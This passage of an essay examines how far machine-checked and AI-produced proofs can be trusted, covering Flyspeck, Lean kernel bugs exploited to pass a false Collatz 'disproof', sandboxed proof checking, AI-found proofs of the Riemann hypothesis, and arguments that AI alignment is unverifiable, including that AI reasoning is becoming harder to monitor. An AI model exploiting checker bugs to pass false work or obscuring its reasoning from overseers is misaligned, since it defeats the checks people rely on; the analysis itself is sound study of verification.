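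The computer calculations for the Kepler conjecture took far more code than those for the four color theorem. In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues count over 50,000 lines for Hales's calculations and 137,000 for Ferguson's, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the 1997 four color proof.

A panel of twelve referees reviewed the proof of the Kepler conjecture, mostly in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. Every claim they checked in detail was essentially correct, and they reported "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was correct. But the proof had a complicated structure and a great many inequalities with no pattern to them, so people could not reliably check every step. Hales (2022) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the referees finally "became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared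 in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification. The editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* then adopted a policy for papers with computer-assisted proofs, under which referees might not check the computer part line by line but would examine what the authors had done to prevent errors.

### Flyspeck

Hales was frustrated by the delay, and in January 2003 he announced a project to produce a formal proof that would not need referees of this kind. He called it Flyspeck, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". An international team finished it in August 2014 and published the official account in 2017. The project took about 20 work-years and half a million lines of proof scripts.

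| Part of the proof | Size | Proof assistant | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | about 300 pages of text | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| List of tame graphs | 18,762 graphs | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | nearly 1,000, in over 23,000 pieces | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor hours |

No single run verified the whole proof of the Kepler conjecture. The main theorem in HOL Light is that the conjecture is true *if* the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. Other runs established those two conditions, and the team had to combine the results.

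The team verified the inequalities in many parallel sessions of HOL Light, which cannot pass a theorem from one session to another without proving it again. They therefore built a modified version that accepts a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint of the theorem and every definition and axiom behind it matches. They used this version only to assemble the inequalities.

The list of tame graphs was harder to connect. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had proved it complete in Isabelle, a different proof assistant, so the team translated the statement of their theorem into HOL Light by hand and assumed it there without proof. Hales and colleagues argue that this is legitimate because each graph has at most fifteen nodes, which makes the theorem equivalent to an enormous but finite list of true-or-false conditions that must come out the same in both systems. The argument requires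 a faithful translation, and they call the translation their "single greatest vulnerability to error". In his 2022 retrospective, Hales still considered it the project's weakest link. Experiments by a colleague suggested that HOL Light could do the classification itself in about 3,000 hours.

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in a step of the original proof that treated certain regions as simple polygons. The argument for doing so was incomplete, and Hales and his colleagues had to finish it. They also found a bug in the old program that listed the graphs. It had done no harm in 1998, but it caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs.

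By then the proof was very different. Hales had adopted a new way of dividing up space, introduced by Christian Marchal in 2007, and replaced all the nonlinear inequalities. The team therefore does not claim to have verified the 1998 proof or its code. Gonthier didn't verify Appel and Haken's calculations either, since he followed the 1997 proof. Formal verification confirmed both theorems, but it remains unknown whether the original calculations were free of mistakes.

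Hales thinks some of the labor was avoidable. He writes that nobody should verify code that wasn't written with verification in mind, and that he broke this rule himself. At one point he was struggling to prove correct an old Java program that had been translated into ML, then Isabelle, then HOL Light. Formalization now takes much less work because of AI. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales reports that Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

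### What still has to be trusted

Someone who doubts a formal proof can still question the definitions, the logic, the kernel, the compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, and the hardware.

Hales and his team kept their definitions simple. Their formal statement says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a ball-shaped container of radius r holds at most πr³/√18 + cr² centers of unit balls. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the number of centers by r³ gives roughly the share of the container that the balls fill. The bound on that share is π/√18 + c/r, and c/r shrinks to zero as the container grows. A mathematician can confirm in a few minutes that this is Kepler's claim. The team also proved small test theorems, such as one showing that the constant named "pi" is as close as it should be to the partial sums of a well-known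 series for π.

The logic is unlikely to be at fault. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner on the type theory behind Coq and Lean. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into this type theory, and how to translate a version of the type theory into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore mean a contradiction in the extended set theory too.

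The kernel turned out to be the more immediate worry. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted the proof, but it was wrong and relied on a missing check in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which a person could derive any statement. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. A separately written checker called nanoda had also accepted the false proof, because Kumar used a version with an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed.

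This was one of several such bugs. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found another earlier that month, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found more with an AI specialized in security. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes that other proof assistants had a similar run of bug discoveries. He adds that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

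The bugs weaken an argument Gonthier made for trusting Coq. He pointed out that people test general-purpose software on countless other jobs, probably far more thoroughly than any one mathematician's mind gets tested. This is good evidence that the software will handle ordinary proofs correctly, but years of ordinary use did not reveal the Collatz bug because an ordinary user was very unlikely to trigger it. To trust proofs from a person or an AI that searches for flaws, we need a kernel that is correct on every possible input.

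Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, blames the design of Lean and Coq. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that they build complicated constructions into the kernel, while HOL Light and Isabelle derive them from a few axioms outside it, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda rejected all the faulty proofs that exploited the bugs Selsam found. This partly answers Paulson, but the proofs were deliberate tests whose results no mathematician had believed.

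Lean's developers responded by adding checkers. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four besides its own kernel, and by December Lean's public collection had 36. One of the four, con-leche, has a proof of its own correctness, which Anthropic's Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction unless that set theory is inconsistent. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz "disproof", but not mistakes in the compiler, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler error would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed.

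### Has this answered Tymoczko?

Tymoczko objected that mathematicians accept the four color theorem because of empirical facts about a machine. Gonthier more or less agrees about the facts, writing in *Formal Proof* that people can establish a checker's validity "empirically because it does run on many inputs". His work changed which program they have to rely on, from one written for a single theorem in 1976 to a small kernel that has checked a great many proofs. A person can survey the kernel of HOL Light and the definitions, but still cannot survey the run.

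Con-leche goes a step further, because a proof that the program is correct replaces some of the evidence from testing. However, Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Other checkers can check it too, but each of them is a program running on a machine. The usual way to gain confidence in such runs is to repeat them with different software and on different hardware, much as a laboratory repeats a measurement with another instrument. Three groups did this for Flyspeck. So formal verification moves Tymoczko's objection to a smaller and better-tested program without removing it. (If Burge was right in 1998, facts about the machine were never part of the justification in the first place.)

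Some mathematicians would like to avoid the machine altogether, because they worry about bugs in even a tiny kernel or about cosmic rays upsetting the hardware. In an exchange with Makarius on the Isabelle mailing list, Paulson thought such worries extreme, but he recommended writing formal proofs that people can also read without any tool. Readable scripts would help with most mathematics, but they would not make 20 million cases or 23,000 inequalities surveyable. For the Kepler conjecture, mathematicians first tried traditional peer review. After years of work, it gave them a strong degree of conviction, based on the claims the reviewers had managed to check. That conviction also rests on empirical grounds, and they are weaker than those the formal proof provides.

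## What must be checked before an AI's proof or argument is trusted?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It says that the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all have real part ½, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It follows that the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to the number mathematicians expect.

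Alpöge did not publish a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines of code, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he held it back.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days before the release, on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

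1. Does the formal statement say what people mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not one that only looks like it?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

### Checking the statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that seems to express this for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, the natural numbers. Lean accepts the code as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because ℕ in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. As with Gonthier's maps, this kind of mistake is less dangerous than one that makes the theorem easier to prove.

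An expert can usually read the statement of a theorem quickly, but some theorems need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. One recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the exceptional "sporadic" groups, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked these carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable for this theorem, because if one of the groups had the wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the argument works only because mathematicians already believed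 the classification. With a new conjecture, a successful proof might just mean that someone stated it too weakly.

Sometimes the formal code states a theorem correctly, but it isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard looked at 290 results that came with code and found that in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main theorem would settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" on such a paper could easily assume that it did.

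The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because Mathlib already contained a statement of it, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. That statement leaves out the trivial zeros and the point s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite but Lean still has to assign it a value. The interactive map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. One states the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The other proves both this and Mathlib's statement by citing theorems from the rest of the archive.

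### Checking the code

Compiling the code means running Lean on every file, which is a substantial task for a very large proof. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof.

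Lean code can compile without proving what it seems to prove. Its author might have redefined a symbol, added an axiom, or left a gap marked "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. For high-risk cases such as prize competitions, Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes the intended theorem in a separate "challenge" file. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox, where malicious code can do no damage, and exports the proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it runs the kernel on that data and checks that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a challenge file, relying only on Mathlib, for the proof discussed in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and two separate tools confirmed the match. Rubinstein also found that the theorems use only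 Lean's three standard axioms.

That left the risk of a kernel bug like the one behind the false Collatz disproof. Several independently written checkers, including con-leche, accepted the exported proof.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran comparator on it with six kernels. The run took five hours, and all six accepted the proof.

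### What the checks leave unexplained

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from most to least "digested" and put the Riemann proof last. According to Maier, two days after the release nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. People do know roughly where it comes from. Stepanov's method proves a version of the hypothesis for certain curves using polynomials that have the same zero many times. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, so Claude's idea was to imitate one with a very long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

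Rubinstein is using three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft of November 22 deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a single inequality about powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. In Bassler's terms, the 1976 proof of the four color theorem was globally surveyable even though nobody could go through the calculations. The Riemann proof was not surveyable in either sense when it came out, and Rubinstein's draft is an early step toward making it globally surveyable.

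A proof is not necessarily more trustworthy because people can read it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

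An AI-written paper and the formal proof that comes with it may contain different arguments. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found this in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In such cases, a successful check of the formal proof supports the theorem but not the written proof.

### Yampolskiy's theory of verifiers

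The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had proposed a general theory of such checks ten years earlier. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) defines a *verifier* as an agent that can check a proof step by step from the axioms and establish that the conclusion follows. He wanted mathematicians to study verifiers themselves, as they already study proofs. His main kinds of verifier compare as follows.

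| Verifier | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| One mathematician | Good at sensing weak points and seeing the overall plan | Makes mistakes; cannot get through very long proofs |
| The mathematical community | Many independent readers, so odd opinions drop out | No clear answer to how many readers are enough |
| Proof checker | Patient and accurate, even on proofs nobody can survey | Misses the overall plan; needs an exact formal proof |
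| Oracle (hypothetical) | Answers questions that no program can answer | Nobody knows how to build one |
| Superintelligent AI (hypothetical) | Checks proofs by other superintelligent AI | People cannot verify it |

Yampolskiy also lists hybrid verifiers, usually a mathematician working with a proof checker. The certification of the Riemann proof was a large hybrid, in which people vetted the statement and programs checked the steps. He also lists the "axiomatically correct" verifier, which declares theorems true without disclosing its method. Mathematicians accept its verdicts without justification. Tymoczko's Martian, Simon, fits this description.

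Yampolskiy's central argument is that verification leads to a regress, because a verifier can make mistakes and so needs a second verifier, which in turn needs a third. A verifier that checks itself doesn't help, because a flaw could make it wrongly approve itself. In practice the chain usually ends with a human, whose brain nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that further checking can raise the probability that a proof is correct but never bring it to 100 percent. He says the same about software, which he treats as a special case of proof, and about AI, which is software that can itself serve as a verifier. He therefore calls AI "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". He accepts that the argument applies to itself, and writes that it is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is."

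In a longer 2017 version, he argued that this makes all of mathematics probabilistic. In 2023 he and Mario Brcic published a survey of impossibility results about AI.

### Does the regress show that AI is unverifiable?

The regress shows that no check gives absolute certainty, whether of long division or of a superintelligence, but we can't infer from it how likely a mistake is. By that standard, HOL Light's kernel is as unverifiable as a large language model, even though people can read every line of the kernel and nobody can say what rule the model follows. The conclusion that AI is unverifiable sounds alarming mainly because it leaves out the words "with certainty".

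Burge argued in 1998 that people can rely on a resource for reasoning without first verifying it, and need another check only if they have some reason for doubt. On this view, the regress of checks would not start without such a reason.

There is also a problem with Yampolskiy's more optimistic claim that probabilistic methods can give us as much assurance as we are willing to devote resources to. Suppose each of three checkers has a one in a thousand chance of accepting a certain false proof. The chance that all three accept it is one in a billion if their mistakes are independent, but still one in a thousand if they all contain the same mistake. Adding checkers also doesn't help if the formal statement is wrong.

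Yampolskiy names Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Rice's theorem as further obstacles. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. No program can decide, for every statement, whether such a system proves it. These limits don't prevent anyone from checking a proof they already have, because a formal proof has a finite number of steps and a checker tests each one and stops. Unverifiable World's *The Mathematician at the Wall* states, "Checking is decidable, theoremhood is undecidable." Before 2026 mathematicians had no method that was sure to tell them whether the Riemann hypothesis had a proof, but once they had Alpöge's code, they needed only computer time to check it.

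Rice's theorem (1953) establishes that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, such as always stopping, unless all programs have the property or none do. This rules out a universal test for safe behavior, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as Breitner and Claude did for con-leche. A comparable proof about a large neural network may be far beyond anyone's reach, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is.

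### Two impossibility results from 2026

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states Yampolskiy's idea mathematically. It treats an AI as a program and the AI's safety as a property of the outputs it gives for each input. Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for every program. Limiting the test to finite machines doesn't solve the problem, because by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. But Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed finite system, although the search may take too long to be practical.

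He then considers AI that rewrites its own code. For certain kinds of rewriting, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a rewrite leaves a safe program safe and an unsafe one unsafe. He concludes that even when we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell us whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each rewrite produces a program that gives no answer for any input except possibly 0. Every rewritten program is therefore unsafe, so a test that always returns "unsafe" is always right. No algorithm can decide in this example whether the current program is safe, but his conclusion assumes we already know that. For some other kinds of rewriting, the next version's safety is undecidable, so the limit is real but narrower than he claims.

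Gumbau Mezquita also proves a version of the regress, in which every AI supervisor has an AI supervisor of its own and no level ever has a guarantee. He assumes that every supervisor is a general-purpose system that rewrites itself, but a proof checker is not general-purpose and doesn't rewrite itself. It can be a small, fixed program and still check the work of a far more capable system, because that system does the hard job of finding the proof. Yampolskiy himself hoped that each generation of a self-improving AI would produce a proof of its safety for outsiders to check. Gumbau Mezquita rightly regards such schemes as a sacrifice, since the AI would have to give up any change it couldn't prove safe.

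In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no AI can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. They call an AI *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a human can give a provably correct solution.

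Suppose an AI, A, is asked whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes as input a program P and a record of A's working. If the record shows a genuine run of A that ends with the verdict "P always stops", G runs P on this same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops immediately. If A is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly judged to stop. But A can never say that G always stops, because someone could then give G a copy of itself and the record of that verdict, and G would have to return something different from its own output. So A has to reply "don't know", even though anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G always stops.

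Under these strict definitions, a single program built around A is enough to rule out human-level reasoning in A, although Panigrahy and Sharan accept that A could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The human's only advantage is assuming that A is accurate, and the human's proof fails if A is not. The theorem means that A must sometimes fail to answer, but it gives no reason to doubt the answers A does give.

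### Arguments that are not formal proofs

Suppose an AI writes ten pages arguing that a new bridge design is safe. A proof checker can't check the argument, first of all because "safe" hasn't been precisely defined. It might mean that the bridge will carry a certain load, in winds up to a certain speed, for fifty years, with a chance of failure below some limit. Engineers could reasonably choose different definitions. By contrast, number theorists agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, even though no one has proved it.

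The steps are not explicit either. The AI may write that the joints resemble those of existing bridges and should therefore last as long. No rule of logic determines whether this follows, so an engineer has to judge whether the resemblance is close enough. A long argument may contain dozens of such judgments, each plausible.

The premises also depend on observation. A formal proof could show that the stress in a beam stays below a limit, given the beam's dimensions and the load, but not that the steel on the site is as strong as the supplier says. So even on Burge's most generous view, nobody can know a priori that the bridge is safe, whether the argument comes from an AI or a human engineer. Yampolskiy quotes Brian Cantwell Smith's warning that a program "proven correct" may still not do what its users intend.

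Formalizing the calculations would still help, because the AI would have to list its assumptions, which engineers could then test. Listing them is harder when the design is itself an AI system. Yampolskiy, citing Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh, notes that it may be impossible even to say which features of such a system's environment a model would have to include.

When an argument has gaps, readers often fill them by trusting the author. If the author is an AI, they might read the reasoning it wrote out along the way to check whether it considered the right things. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. This doesn't affect formal proofs, but engineers who review the bridge have to supply the missing steps and test the premises themselves. Otherwise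 they are relying on how well the AI's earlier designs have held up, the kind of inductive evidence Duede and Davey describe.
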